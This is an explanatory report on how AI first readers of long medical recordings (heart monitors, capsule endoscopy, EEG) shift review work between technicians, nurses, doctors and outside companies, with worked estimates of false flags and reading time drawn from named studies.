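# Human review workload in AI-assisted screening of long medical recordings

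## Long medical recordings and the people who read them

A long medical recording is a signal or video that a device captures from a patient over a period of about an hour to several years, or a series of short recordings that it captures over weeks. The main types are heart-rhythm recordings from monitors worn on the chest or implanted under the skin, videos from a swallowed capsule camera, and recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Doctors order them when a problem comes and goes too unpredictably for a short test to catch, or is somewhere an ordinary examination cannot easily reach. A technician, nurse or doctor, called the reader, then goes through the recording. Most of what the reader sees is normal.

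Artificial intelligence (AI) software can go through the recording first and pass on only the parts that look abnormal. Each part it selects is called a flag, and can be a few seconds of signal, a video frame, an event or the whole recording. The reader then checks the flags instead of searching the recording.

Here, screening means searching a recording for findings, whether or not the patient has symptoms. Public-health programmes use the word more narrowly, for testing people who feel well. Most patients in the studies below already had a complaint, such as palpitations, fainting or suspected bleeding.

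### Wearable heart monitors

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. The classic portable version, the Holter monitor, is a small recorder wired to the chest. It usually runs for 24 to 48 hours and can run for seven days, according to *Zio XT for detecting cardiac arrhythmias* (2020), guidance from NICE, which advises the health service in England on new technologies. Newer patch monitors stick directly to the chest and record for up to 14 days. They commonly record one channel, while a Holter records two or three, but patients tolerate them for longer. The *2025 Japanese Heart Rhythm Society / Japanese Circulation Society Consensus Statement* (Ikeda, Ashihara and colleagues, 2025) recommends keeping wired recordings to 48 hours or less because wearing the device is a burden.

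The 86 one-day Holter recordings in *Recognition of Supraventricular Arrhythmias in Holter ECG Recordings by ECHOView Color Map* had a median of 88,862 heartbeats each, or about 3,500 pages of ECG. At that rate, a two-week recording would contain more than a million beats.

Readers look for arrhythmias, or abnormal heart rhythms. The important ones include atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm of the upper chambers that raises the risk of stroke), ventricular tachycardia (a fast rhythm from the lower chambers), long pauses, and block of the signal between the upper and lower chambers. For *Evaluation of an Ambulatory ECG Analysis Platform Using Deep Neural Networks*, Fiorina, Maupain and colleagues (2022) collected 1,000 consecutive 24-hour Holter recordings from three hospitals in the Paris area and found a major rhythm abnormality in 22.2% of them.

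Longer recordings detect more arrhythmias. In *Comparison of continuous 24‑hour and 14‑day ECG monitoring*, 83 patients with stroke or fainting wore both a 24-hour Holter monitor and a 14-day patch. The patch detected an arrhythmia in 69.9% of them and the Holter in 21.7%. Most of the difference came from supraventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that is often harmless. The patch also detected atrial fibrillation in five patients, and the Holter in none. The extra days therefore produce some findings that change treatment and many that mainly need review.

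Trained technicians usually do the detailed reading and a doctor signs off. At the British hospitals studied in *Detection of unknown atrial fibrillation by prolonged ECG monitoring*, cardiac physiologists (specialist heart-test staff) analysed seven-day Holter recordings and two cardiology physicians reviewed their work. With the Zio XT patch, the manufacturer's algorithm analyses the recording first, the manufacturer's technicians check its output, and the referring clinician interprets the report.

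Published reading times for a 24-hour Holter are short. The electrophysiologists (heart-rhythm specialists) in the study by Fiorina and colleagues took a median of 6.0 minutes with conventional software. In *AI-based strategy enables faster Holter ECG analysis with equivalent clinical accuracy*, the average was 11.5 minutes, on 159 recordings that the researchers had chosen for their many abnormalities. These times are possible because conventional software sorts the beats by fixed rules and the reader works from its summary, so even a reading done without AI relies on a computer. Looking at all 3,500 pages in six minutes would mean reading nearly ten pages a second.

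### Implanted heart monitors

An implanted heart monitor, also called a loop recorder or an insertable cardiac monitor, is a small device under the skin that tracks the heart rhythm for up to several years. Doctors usually implant one to investigate unexplained fainting or unexplained stroke, and the device sends its data to the hospital every day, as *Efficiency Improvement of the Clinical Pathway in Cardiac Monitor Insertion and Follow-Up* describes. Staff receive routine scheduled reports and short strips that the device saved because its own rules detected something, rather than years of continuous signal.

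In *Clinic Time Required for Remote and In-Person Management of Patients*, Seiler, Biundo and colleagues (2021) had observers time staff with stopwatches at 11 clinics in the United States and Europe. Staff spent an average of 11.3 minutes in Europe and 12.9 minutes in the United States on each transmission from an implanted monitor, and a patient generated 36 to 39 transmissions a year. Including clinic visits, staff spent 7.7 to 9.3 hours per patient per year, compared with 1.6 to 2.4 hours for a patient with a pacemaker or defibrillator. In the American clinics, nurses did about half of the transmission review, and doctors, physician assistants and nurse practitioners did about a third. In the British clinics, physiologists did all of the transmission review.

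*Implantable cardiac monitors* reports a much lower figure: nine reviewers needed 34 seconds per strip, or 83 minutes per patient per year. The two results are compatible because the 34 seconds cover looking at a strip and judging it, while Seiler's team also counted logging in, documentation, scheduling and billing. *Real-world use of insertable cardiac monitor remote programming* reports 7.1 hours per patient-year, close to the higher estimate. However, it takes its 11.3 minutes from the earlier work and adds only its own count of transmissions, so it supports the volume but provides no new evidence on review time.

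### Capsule endoscopy

In capsule endoscopy, the patient swallows a camera the size of a large pill, which photographs the gut as it travels. Doctors use it mostly for the small bowel, which is hard to reach with ordinary endoscopes. Piccirelli, Mussetto and colleagues (2022), in *New Generation Express View*, followed 126 patients at six Italian centres, nearly all with suspected bleeding. The capsule spent an average of 293 minutes in the small bowel, taking three pictures a second, and the full recordings contained more than 90,000 images per patient. Readers look for bleeding, abnormal blood vessels, ulcers, polyps and tumours.

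Colon capsule endoscopy applies the same idea to the large bowel, to look for polyps and cancers. The readers are typically gastroenterologists, but nurses also read the recordings. *Evaluation of Performance in Colon Capsule Endoscopy Reading by Endoscopy Nurses* compares expert nurses with novice nurses and novice physicians.

A small-bowel video generally takes 30 to 120 minutes to read, and the studies that Piccirelli's team cite report averages of 50 to 75 minutes. Their own readers took a median of 71 minutes (range 26 to 340) to watch the video and select images, not including the time spent writing the report. Reading time also depends on experience. In *Artificial intelligence that determines the clinical significance of capsule endoscopy images*, four experts reading without AI averaged 53 minutes a video, and four trainees averaged 81.

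### Long-term EEG

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp. Readers search it for seizures, which may cause no visible movement, and for epileptiform discharges, brief abnormal spikes between seizures that are a sign of epilepsy. A routine EEG lasts around half an hour and often misses them. *Artificial intelligence in electroencephalography analysis for epilepsy diagnosis and management* (Wang, Yuan and Jing, 2025) reports detection rates for epileptiform discharges of 40–50% on a first routine test and 70–80% with 24 hours of recording.

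Intensive care units record for longer still, to catch seizures in patients who are unconscious or sedated. *Risk Factors for Seizures Among Young Children Monitored With Continuous Electroencephalography* describes a children's hospital where monitoring often ran for 24 to 48 hours and sometimes much longer. Technicians were on duty around the clock, and a neurophysiologist (a doctor who specialises in such recordings) reviewed the trace at least three times a day, typically every two to four hours. Review is spread across the day and cannot be postponed, because a seizure in progress needs treatment.

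Estimates of EEG reading time differ by a factor of about three. *Automated Long-Term EEG Review* quotes an earlier measurement of 38 minutes for each 24 hours of recording, rising to 44 minutes when seizures were present. *Detection of seizure patterns with multichannel amplitude-integrated EEG* gives one and a half to two hours, but as a remark about past practice, without timings to support it. The first figure is better for planning because it was measured.

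### Why the reading is hard

Even when many patients have an abnormality, it may appear only briefly in each recording. In the Italian capsule series, 78 of the 122 patients whose small bowel the capsule reached had a significant finding there. A lesion may occupy a few frames among tens of thousands, and a reader whose attention lapses for a second or two can miss it. Playing the video faster saves time, but readers miss more findings.

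In *How many capsule endoscopy cases can be read before accuracy is affected?*, Beg, Card and colleagues (2018) gave 16 experienced readers and 16 novices six capsule videos each, in random order. They compared what the readers marked with a reference reading by two experts who had not read the videos back to back. Experienced readers found 48.3% of the lesions on average, and novices 21.3%. The experienced group's detection fell after the first video and then levelled off; Piccirelli and colleagues put the fall at 20%. The novices did not get worse, possibly because they were still learning. Neither the readers' own ratings of their fatigue nor a reaction-time test tracked the loss of accuracy.

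Because the videos were read in random order, the decline can't be explained by the first videos being simpler. Tiredness is not proven to be the cause, though, because readers were also 25% faster by the sixth video than on the first, and haste would produce misses too. The 20% figure comes from one experiment with 16 experienced readers, so it is too rough to use as a constant in a staffing plan. The low detection rate at the start is arguably the more important result, because a study that compares AI with an unaided reader may be comparing it with someone who misses half of the lesions.

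*Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography* (2025) covers 14,606 heart recordings, averaging 14 days, that certified technicians and an AI model both analysed. Panels of cardiologists judged a sample of the events. The technicians missed a critical arrhythmia altogether in 44.3 of every 1,000 patients, and the AI in 3.2. The gap seemed to widen with length. The technicians had about 8 times as many misses as the AI on recordings of one or two days and about 18 times as many on those of eight days or more, although the margins of error overlap. Time pressure, overload and the limits of working memory are plausible reasons. The technicians also worked with an older rule-based program, which may have caused some of the misses.

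### What an AI first reader does

The platform that Fiorina and colleagues tested follows the usual steps. The hospital uploads the recording, and software filters out electrical noise. A neural network, which is a program that learns patterns from labelled examples, marks the waves of each heartbeat. Another network labels each ten-second segment as normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation, ventricular tachycardia, noise or another category. The cardiologist then opens a list of proposed episodes next to the full signal and accepts or corrects them. Express View, the capsule software in the Italian study, instead picks out frames that look diseased and drops near-duplicates of neighbouring frames. It removed 94.8% of the images, and the reader watched the rest as a shorter film.

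Human-in-the-loop means that a person examines the AI's output and can overrule it before it affects the patient's care. In *Rewiring the brain*, Kahlon, Umasuthan and Debnath (2026) argue for using AI this way in EEG, to sort recordings under a neurologist's supervision. However, the term covers quite different arrangements. The cardiologists in Fiorina's study could scroll through the whole trace. In direct-to-physician reporting, the doctor confirms the episodes that the AI selected and no member of staff looks at the unflagged remainder, so that part of the recording has no human in the loop. Someone also has to do the checking, so an AI first reader can move work between staff as well as remove it.

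### Measuring accuracy

An AI first reader typically gives each stretch of recording a score for how likely it is to contain a finding. The threshold is the score above which it raises a flag. Three measures describe the result:

- Sensitivity is the share of true findings that the AI flags.
- Specificity is the share of normal material that it correctly leaves alone.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are true findings. The others are false flags.

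The table applies the results of the 14,606-recording study to 10,000 patients and a single arrhythmia, ventricular tachycardia lasting at least ten seconds. Each flag marks one patient's entire recording.

| | Arrhythmia present | Arrhythmia absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI raises a flag | 66 | 177 | 243 |
| AI raises no flag | 1 | 9,756 | 9,757 |
| Total | 67 | 9,933 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is 66 out of 67 and specificity is 9,756 out of 9,933, both about 98%. Positive predictive value is 66 out of 243, or 27%, so nearly three flags in four are false. Only about one patient in 150 has this arrhythmia, so even a small error rate among the patients without it produces more false flags than true ones. For atrial fibrillation, the same AI had a slightly lower specificity, 96.9%, yet 82.3% of its flags were true, because about one patient in eight had the condition. Estimating how much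 checking a detector will create therefore requires knowing how common the finding is among the patients who will use it, as well as the detector's sensitivity and specificity.

Lowering the threshold might recover the one missed patient, but staff would have more false flags to clear. Raising it would have the opposite effect. The true number of misses may be higher than one, because any arrhythmia that both the AI and the technicians overlooked never reached the cardiologists and does not appear in the table.

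Sensitivity also depends on whether it is counted by patient or by lesion. When Piccirelli and colleagues compared reading with Express View against a standard reading, sensitivity was 86% by patient and 80% by lesion. In the per-patient count, a patient with three ulcers counts as a success if the reader finds one of them. That may be good enough for deciding whether to treat, but not for counting polyps.

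## Mapping who does the work when AI reads first

Several people work on a long recording before it becomes a report, and an AI first reader usually changes the work of more than one of them. Most published studies time only one person, typically the doctor. Anyone who sets up or evaluates a pathway therefore needs to map it by listing every step, who does it now, and who will do it once the AI is in place.

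### Drawing the map

Seven steps cover most pathways.

1. Upload. Someone collects the recorder, copies the recording to a computer and checks it. If the AI runs on a company's computers, someone also removes the patient's details and sends the file.
2. AI run. The software analyses the recording and raises its flags. This takes no staff time unless it fails, but someone has to notice when it does.
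3. Queue. The flags wait until a person opens them. The map should name who looks at the queue and how often, because a seizure cannot wait as long as a polyp can.
4. Pre-reading. A nurse or technician checks the AI's selections, removes obvious false flags and annotates the rest. Some pathways skip this step.
5. Clinician review. The responsible clinician judges the remaining selections and makes the diagnosis.
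6. Report. Someone writes up the findings and sends them to whoever ordered the test.
7. Follow-up. The patient gets the result and any further test or treatment.

A single line for "reading" is often too coarse to show which tasks remain with people. *Clinicians' Guide to Artificial Intelligence in Colon Capsule Endoscopy* (Lei, Nia and colleagues, 2023) describes three steps in reading a colon capsule video. The reader first previews the whole video to find landmarks, such as the start of the colon and its two bends. The reader then watches the video from one of the capsule's two cameras at a time, at 8 to 15 pictures a second, and finally goes back over the marked images to describe and annotate them. An AI polyp detector takes over most of the watching, but somebody still has to find the landmarks and write the annotations unless the software does that too.

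The division of work between people and AI can differ greatly, as two large studies show. *Study of capsule endoscopy delivery at scale through enhanced artificial intelligence-enabled analysis* (Lei, Tompkins and colleagues, 2023) describes the design of CESCAIL, which compared ordinary reading of colon capsule videos with an AI pathway at 14 UK centres. *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography*, the study of 14,606 heart recordings described earlier, tested the AI model DeepRhythmAI as a replacement for the technicians.

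| Step | Colon capsule, clinician alone | Colon capsule, CESCAIL's AI pathway | Heart recording, technician reads | Heart recording, direct to physician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload | Hospital | Hospital, which also de-identifies the video and sends it out | Monitor transmits the signal | Monitor transmits the signal |
| Software | Viewing program | AI polyp detector | Rule-based program | DeepRhythmAI |
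| Queue waits for | Clinician | Company's nurse, then clinician | Technician, then physician | Physician |
| Pre-reading | Nobody | Company's nurse | Technician, who reviews the whole recording | Nobody |
| Clinician review | Watches the video | Checks selected images | Checks selected episodes | Checks selected episodes |
| Follow-up | Endoscopy staff | Endoscopy staff | Referring clinic | Referring clinic |

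Comparing the columns shows that some of the work changes from searching to judging flags. Searching time grows with the length of the recording, while judging time grows with the number of flags, so a noisy recording or an over-sensitive detector can take up more of a reviewer's time than a long recording. *Expected Values of Artificial Intelligence in Colon Capsule Endoscopy*, an expert position statement by Triantafyllou, Tziatzios and colleagues (2026), warns that clinicians have to check every flagged frame, and that enough false flags could cancel the time saved and leave readers inattentive to the real ones.

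Work also moves from one role to another, sometimes out of the hospital. *Active Monitoring for AtriaL FIbrillation (AMALFI)* describes a trial of screening for atrial fibrillation in people without symptoms. As with the Zio XT patch, one company, here iRhythm, supplied both the algorithm and the technicians who checked its output. The study team in Oxford spent almost no time reading because it received a finished report and did not check it again.

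Finally, work can move from reading to follow-up tests. A pathway that finds more abnormalities will usually send more patients for further tests, and false flags that get past the reviewer also add to this work. Studies that measure time only until the report is complete do not capture it.

### CESCAIL: the clinician's minutes and the nurse's

CESCAIL sent each patient's video down two routes. On the conventional route, a clinician read the video and wrote the only report used to guide the patient's care. On the AI route, the hospital sent the de-identified video to CorporateHealth International, which owns the polyp detector AiSPEED. A trained nurse at the company's pre-reading service used AiSPEED and recorded the findings in the standard capsule software. The hospital downloaded the result, and a different clinician checked it and wrote a second report.

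The results appeared in two abstracts in 2025. The earlier one, *Is AI the Game-Changer for Polyp Detection in Colon Capsule Endoscopy?* (Lei, Parisi and colleagues, 2025), covered 673 patients. Mean clinician reading time fell from 47.3 minutes per video to 8.7 minutes with AI, a reduction of 82%. The standard deviation with AI was 11.3 minutes, larger than the mean, which suggests that most videos were quick to read and a few took much longer.

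The 8.7 minutes almost certainly exclude the nurse's time. The abstract lists three stages on the AI route (an automated first read, review and annotation by a pre-reader, and the clinician's assessment of selected images), but it attributes the 8.7 minutes to the clinician and gives no time for the pre-reader. The later abstract, *Diagnostic accuracy of CADe-assisted reading versus clinician reading for polyp detection* (Lei, Parsons and colleagues, 2025), describes the same figure only as the mean reading time for AI-assisted reading, which could be taken to cover the whole route. However, its conclusion refers to clinician reading times, and it gives no time for the pre-reader either.

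The missing number may well exist, because Lei and colleagues planned in their 2023 protocol to record the time spent on analysis, and on breaks and pauses, separately for each route. They also limited the comparison of reading times to patients who joined before their test, because hospitals might not have timed the older readings. Neither abstract gives the number of videos behind the two averages.

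The AI route saved staff time only if the nurse took less than 38.6 minutes per video. Without knowing how long the nurse took, nobody can tell whether it saved any time, or how much.

Conventional reading is also an unusual baseline, because standard colon capsule practice may already involve two people. For reading without AI, the 2023 guide by Lei and colleagues recommends allowing at least 45 to 65 minutes for the pre-reader and at least 25 to 35 minutes for the person who validates the result. These are not measured times, but they change what a service should expect.

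| Minutes per video | Pre-reader | Clinician | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CESCAIL, conventional route | None | 47.3 | 47.3 |
| CESCAIL, AI route | Not reported | 8.7 | More than 8.7 |
| Recommended two-person reading, no AI | 45–65 | 25–35 | 70–100 |

A hospital where clinicians read alone might save nearly 39 minutes of clinician time per video, but it would need to hire a pre-reader or buy in the service. A hospital that already has pre-readers would save roughly 16 to 26 minutes of clinician time. Most of the time it could save is in the pre-reader's 45 to 65 minutes, which CESCAIL's abstracts don't cover.

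The nearest evidence on the nurse's time comes from *Artificial intelligence to improve polyp detection and screening time* (Gilabert, Vitrià and colleagues, 2022), which tested an earlier polyp detector. Three experienced endoscopy nurses each read half of 18 videos with ordinary software and half with the AI tool. The tool showed them suspicious images in order of probability, each with the four frames before and after it, and the nurses marked each as a polyp, clear or something else. Ordinary reading took 47 minutes on average and found 81% of the polyps. With the tool, the nurses found 81% in 8 minutes and 88% by the end of the session.

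The 8-minute figure is unsuitable for a staffing plan. The researchers fixed every AI session at 30 minutes and worked out afterwards when the nurses had drawn level, which a nurse at work cannot know. Every video contained at least one polyp, and the nurses were told in advance where the colon began and ended, which they would have to work out for themselves in practice. If CESCAIL's nurse took 8 minutes, the AI route took about 17 minutes of staff time in total. If she took 30, it took about 39, and the saving shrinks from 82% to 18%, though some of the remaining work would have passed from a doctor to a nurse.

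The definition also matters for official targets. Triantafyllou and colleagues ask that AI cut colon capsule reading time by at least half without losing accuracy, but they do not specify whose time. CESCAIL easily meets this target on clinician time. With the pre-reader's time included, it would meet the target only if the pre-reader needed 15 minutes or less.

CorporateHealth had a stake in the outcome. Two of the protocol's authors worked for the company, one as its director, and both also co-wrote the later abstract. The study had public funding, and the protocol gave the hospital-led academic team control of the analysis and reporting.

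### More polyps, more procedures

The AI route also found polyps in more patients than conventional reading did: 47 or 56 more, depending on the abstract, or about one more for every 12 to 14 videos. The earlier abstract reports a diagnostic yield (the share of patients in whom the reading found a polyp) of 71.9% (484 of 673) for the AI route and 63.6% (428) for conventional reading. The later abstract gives 70.6% (475) for the AI route and the same 428 patients for conventional reading, with no explanation for the lower AI figure.

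Most of these were probably genuine. Lei and colleagues checked both routes against an expert panel, and the AI route was more accurate for polyps that needed a follow-up procedure (0.96 against 0.91). The improvement came from polyps smaller than 10 mm, especially hyperplastic polyps, which are usually harmless. For polyps of 10 mm or more, the two routes did equally well.

The number of extra procedures that would follow is harder to work out, because the AI report never affected anyone's care. On the conventional reading, 403 patients (59.9%) needed further investigation, including 243 who needed a colonoscopy and 138 who needed a flexible sigmoidoscopy, a shorter examination of the lower bowel. The abstract by Lei and colleagues describes the yield as polyp detection leading to a follow-up colonoscopy. That can't be literally true, since 428 patients counted towards the conventional yield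 and only 243 needed a colonoscopy.

NICE's *PillCam COLON 2 for investigation of the colon through direct visualisation* (2024) describes the European guideline, which recommends colonoscopy if the capsule shows any polyp of 6 mm or more, or three or more polyps of any size. The NHS pilot lets the clinical team use its judgement when the polyps look hyperplastic. An extra 7 mm polyp therefore leads to a colonoscopy, but an extra 3 mm polyp usually doesn't unless it is the patient's third. A service planning from CESCAIL could reasonably allow for up to eight additional colonoscopies per 100 patients.

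In clinicians' hours, this looks worthwhile. Saving 38.6 minutes on each of twelve videos frees more than seven and a half hours of reading for each additional patient found, and a colonoscopy takes far less time than that. However, saved reading time does not replace colonoscopy appointments, which are scarce and which hospitals largely use the colon capsule to spare. *Economic evaluation of second generation colon capsule endoscopy* (2025) projected that the capsule would be less effective and more expensive than going straight to colonoscopy, but that it could have the advantage of freeing endoscopy capacity. Each further referral uses up some of that capacity, though a patient whose precancerous polyp is removed also benefits.

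AI will not reduce some of the follow-up work. *Polyp Matching in Colon Capsule Endoscopy* lists three reasons why patients need another examination: poor bowel preparation, a capsule whose battery runs out before it leaves the body, and a finding that needs a biopsy or removal. In CESCAIL, the capsule came out in time in only 77.1% of patients, so nearly a quarter had an incomplete test, however well anyone read the recording.

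### Who can be a pre-reader

Pre-reading predates AI. According to *Small-Bowel Capsule Endoscopy*, the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy accepts qualified nurses and trained technicians as pre-readers because they identify abnormalities about as well as doctors. The treating physician remains responsible for the diagnosis. The society suggests reading at least 30 to 50 small-bowel recordings to become proficient and 30 to 50 a year to stay proficient.

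By those numbers, a hospital with 100 small-bowel recordings a year has enough for only two or three pre-readers, which leaves little cover for holidays and sickness. That may be one reason to buy the service from a company. CorporateHealth sells capsule endoscopy as a managed service, and UKRI's *CESCAIL* project page describes it as the only provider to the NHS in Scotland. A hospital that buys the service should still include the company's nurse on its map, because it pays for the nurse's time through the invoice.

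The evidence on nurses' accuracy is mostly reassuring. *Training in Capsule Endoscopy* reviews studies in which nurses missed no serious abnormality that expert physicians found, but marked more unimportant findings. The clinician then has more images to review and spends longer on them. The studies tested nurses who watched the videos themselves. Checking AI selections is a different skill, and a nurse who does nothing else may get too little practice at searching videos to take over when the software is down. Lei and colleagues also worry in their guide that relying too heavily on AI would erode staff's ability to recognise polyps.

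A colon capsule detector may also cover fewer conditions than a human reader. The CESCAIL software searched only for polyps, and the protocol lists inflammatory bowel disease, abnormal blood vessels and infection among the conditions it did not cover. If the pre-reader views only the software's selections, nobody is looking for these conditions, but watching the rest of the video as well removes much of the time saving. The map should state which the pre-reader does.

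### DeepRhythmAI: taking the technician out

In heart monitoring, a certified technician reads the recording before the physician does. The recordings in *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography* came from American patients whose doctors had ordered monitoring between 2016 and 2019. Each recording had been reviewed in full by one of 167 technicians at an independent testing centre, with the help of a rule-based program. The technicians verified every event the program had detected, relabelled stretches of noise, looked at the moments when patients had pressed the symptom button, and chose the episodes for the physician's report.

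The researchers later ran DeepRhythmAI over the same recordings. The rates of missed critical arrhythmias given earlier, 3.2 per 1,000 patients for the AI and 44.3 for the technicians, include some dangerous rhythms that were mislabeled as another dangerous rhythm. A physician would still see these episodes in the report, so the rates that exclude them, 2.3 per 1,000 for the AI and 39.4 for the technicians, are better for judging a pathway.

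The AI raised more false flags than the technicians, 12 per 1,000 patient-days compared with 5. Over a 14-day recording, that is about one false flag per six recordings for the AI and one per fourteen for the technicians. These estimates are rough, with interquartile ranges of 6 to 74 for the AI and 2 to 153 for the technicians. The article also reports overall false-positive rates of 6.3% and 2.3% over the full recordings, and it is not clear how these fit with the per-recording figures. Given this uncertainty, a service would do better to count its own false flags.

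Taken at face value, the headline rates imply about 168 false flags per 1,000 fourteen-day recordings with the AI and 70 with the technicians. The additional 98 would go to the physician. In a post accompanying *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography*, four of its authors describe the extra false positives as something for physicians to "review and reject", and consider them a small drawback given far fewer missed diagnoses. For every 1,000 patients, the physician would also receive about 37 more with a real critical arrhythmia. Finding these patients is the purpose of the screening, but reviewing their recordings adds work, some of it urgent.

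The burden depends heavily on the rhythm, as the share of flags that the cardiologists confirmed shows.

| Critical arrhythmia | AI flags confirmed | Technician flags confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation, 30 seconds or more | 82% | 89% |
| Supraventricular tachycardia, 30 seconds or more | 71% | 66% |
| Pause of 3.5 seconds or more | 66% | 91% |
| Complete block between upper and lower chambers | 51% | 76% |
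| Ventricular tachycardia, 10 seconds or more | 27% | 68% |

The AI does worst on ventricular tachycardia, pauses and complete block, the alerts a physician most needs to review the same day. These figures also cover only the critical rhythms. For second-degree block, a milder conduction problem, the cardiologists confirmed 42% of the AI's flags and 78% of the technicians'. If the report includes such findings, the physician will have to review well over one false flag per six recordings.

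The study did not measure reading time, either for technicians or for physicians checking the AI's episodes. No physician received an AI report during the study, because the comparison used old recordings. The accompanying post mentions more than 1,500 hours of work by the cardiologist panels, but that was beat-by-beat labelling for research, which is nothing like clinical work. The article suggests that AI could substantially reduce labour costs. This is plausible, since technicians would no longer fully review each two-week recording, but the size of the saving is unknown, as is the cost of physicians' time, which is more expensive than technicians' time.

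Someone would also need to take over some of the technician's other tasks. The study tested whether the AI labelled rhythms correctly, but not whether it could put together a usable report or match the patient's symptoms to the trace. The technicians knew each patient's age, sex and reason for monitoring, and the AI did not. Medicalgorithmics, the company behind DeepRhythmAI, also makes the two-lead recorder that produced the signals, and results may differ on other devices, according to the study.

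The comparison also left out a third arrangement, in which a technician checks only the AI's flags. The AMALFI trial used a similar arrangement. This would keep most false flags away from physicians and spare technicians the full recording, but a technician could wrongly dismiss a real arrhythmia before any doctor saw it. The technicians in the study worked with an older program, so their misses are weak evidence of how they would do with DeepRhythmAI's selections.

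### A table to fill in

A service can record its own map in the table below. In each cell, staff write the minutes per recording before AI, then a slash, then the minutes with AI. A zero means the role does nothing at that step, and a question mark means nobody has measured it. For CESCAIL, the clinician review entry in the doctor's column would be 47.3 / 8.7, and the pre-reading entry in the outside company's column would be 0 / ?. In the last row, tests per 100 patients are more useful than minutes.

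| Step | Clerical or support staff | Technician or nurse | Doctor | Outside company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing and uploading the recording | / | / | / | / |
| Checking that the AI run worked | / | / | / | / |
| Opening the queue and handling urgent flags | / | / | / | / |
| Marking landmarks and grading recording quality | / | / | / | / |
| Searching the recording | / | / | / | / |
| Pre-reading the AI's flags | / | / | / | / |
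| Clinician review | / | / | / | / |
| Writing and sending the report | / | / | / | / |
| Reading a sample of what the AI did not flag | / | / | / | / |
| Follow-up tests, per 100 patients | / | / | / | / |

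## Estimating the number of flags and the staff needed to review them

A service that has not timed its own reviews can still estimate how much review work a detector will create. One formula gives the number of flags, and a second converts that number into minutes of review.

> Flags per recording = (true findings × sensitivity) + (hours recorded × false flags per hour)

> Review minutes per recording = opening and reporting time + (flags × minutes per flag)

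Suppose a 24-hour recording contains ten true events, and the detector catches 90% of them and raises two false flags an hour. The reviewer gets 9 true flags and 48 false ones. If opening the recording and writing the report take five minutes and each flag takes ten seconds, the review takes 14.5 minutes. A better detector doesn't shorten the first five minutes, so it can save little time on recordings that already have few flags.

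### Rare findings and long recordings

When a finding is rare, most flags for it are false, as with ventricular tachycardia earlier. In the first formula, the number of false flags grows with every hour recorded, even if the patient has no findings.

In *Real‐world epilepsy monitoring with ultra‐long‐term subcutaneous electroencephalography*, Viana, Duun‐Henriksen and colleagues (2025) followed ten people with treatment-resistant epilepsy for up to 15 months. A small electrode under the scalp recorded two channels of brain activity while the patients lived at home. The study collected 71,984 hours of signal containing 754 seizures, or about one seizure for every four days of recording. The seizure detector raised a median of 3.4 false flags a day. The results section gives a median sensitivity of 70.5%, at which the detector would raise about 0.18 true flags a day, so roughly one flag in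 20 would be a seizure. The discussion section gives the median sensitivity as 88.8%, which would make it one in 16.

The share of flags that are true is even lower for people with fewer seizures. *Real world testing and cost‐effectiveness analysis of subcutaneous EEG (REAL‐ASE)* (McWilliam, Viana and colleagues, 2025) describes a British trial of the same implant that accepts people with as few as ten seizures a year. In earlier testing, the trial's detector detected 89% of seizures and raised 5.5 false flags per 24 hours. At those rates, someone with ten seizures who wore the device all year would generate about 9 true flags and 2,000 false ones.

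A detector with high specificity can still produce many false flags, because a long recording gives it so many chances to be wrong. *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology*, a review, describes an EEG network with 99% specificity and just under 0.2 false detections a minute. At that rate, it could produce nearly 290 false flags a day.

Longer recordings take more work to review, even with the same AI. A 14-day recording produces about 14 times as many false flags as a one-day recording from the same patient. Whether the extra flags are worth checking depends on the clinical question. If the doctor wants to know whether a patient has atrial fibrillation at all, one clear episode on day two is enough, and the flags from the next 12 days add little. If the doctor wants to know how often seizures happen, every extra day adds useful information.

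### What one second per flag can mean

*Ultrafast review of ambulatory EEGs with deep learning* (Da Silva Lourenço et al., 2023) reports some of the fastest AI-assisted reading of long recordings. An existing neural network flagged two-second stretches that looked like epileptiform discharges in 100 EEGs recorded outside the hospital, averaging 20.6 hours each. One expert reviewed the flags and decided whether each recording contained any discharges.

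The expert agreed with the original report on 97 of the 100 recordings, correctly identifying 39 of the 42 positive ones and all 58 negative ones. The three missed recordings contained discharges that the flags had not revealed. Reviewing all 100 took about four hours, or 2.4 minutes each.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for automated detection of interictal epileptiform discharges*, report that the network flagged about 7.1 candidates per hour, or about 146 over 20.6 hours. The expert reviewed them in 2.4 minutes, about one second per flag, including the time to open the recording and record a conclusion. Each flag covered two seconds of signal.

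The expert probably only had to decide whether discharges were present and could stop at the first convincing one, since it seems implausible that anyone judged 146 traces individually at that speed. The number of flags probably also varied between recordings. A recording full of true discharges might have hundreds of flags, of which the reader needs to check only a few, while a normal recording might have a handful. Half of the recordings took less than two minutes, which fits this.

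A planner therefore cannot use one second as the time per flag in the second formula, because that figure comes from one expert's quick yes-or-no readings of recordings from one centre. Counting the discharges or finding where in the brain they start would take longer.

The study's claim of a 50- to 75-fold saving also depends on how long ordinary reading takes. It implies two to three hours per recording. At the measured rate given earlier, 38 minutes for each 24 hours of signal, ordinary reading would take about 33 minutes and the saving would be about 14-fold. That is still large, but it disappears if checking is slow. Reviewing 146 flags takes as long as ordinary reading at 13 seconds per flag, and would take 83 minutes at the 34 seconds per strip that reviewers needed for implanted heart monitors.

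Newer detectors still raise many false flags on long recordings. Li, Goldenholz and colleagues (2025), in *Expert-Level Detection of Epilepsy Markers in EEG on Short and Long Timescales*, tested a model called SpikeNet2, which raised nine false flags an hour when set to catch 90% of discharges, compared with 52 for its predecessor. On a recording of 20.6 hours, that would be 185 false flags instead of 1,071. Li and colleagues say the lower rate minimises the need for expert double-checking, which is reasonable for a half-hour routine test with four or five false flags, but a full-day recording would have 216.

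Ma and colleagues also describe a newer prospective study that is closer to practice, with 149 patients at three centres and 377 hours of EEG with synchronised video. At 80% sensitivity, the detector raised 0.16 to 0.31 false flags a minute, or about 200 to 380 over 20.6 hours. These rates are not directly comparable with the 7.1 flags per hour, which include true flags. None of the newer figures comes with a reading time, and *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* still lists reading time and the burden of false alerts among things prospective studies need to test.

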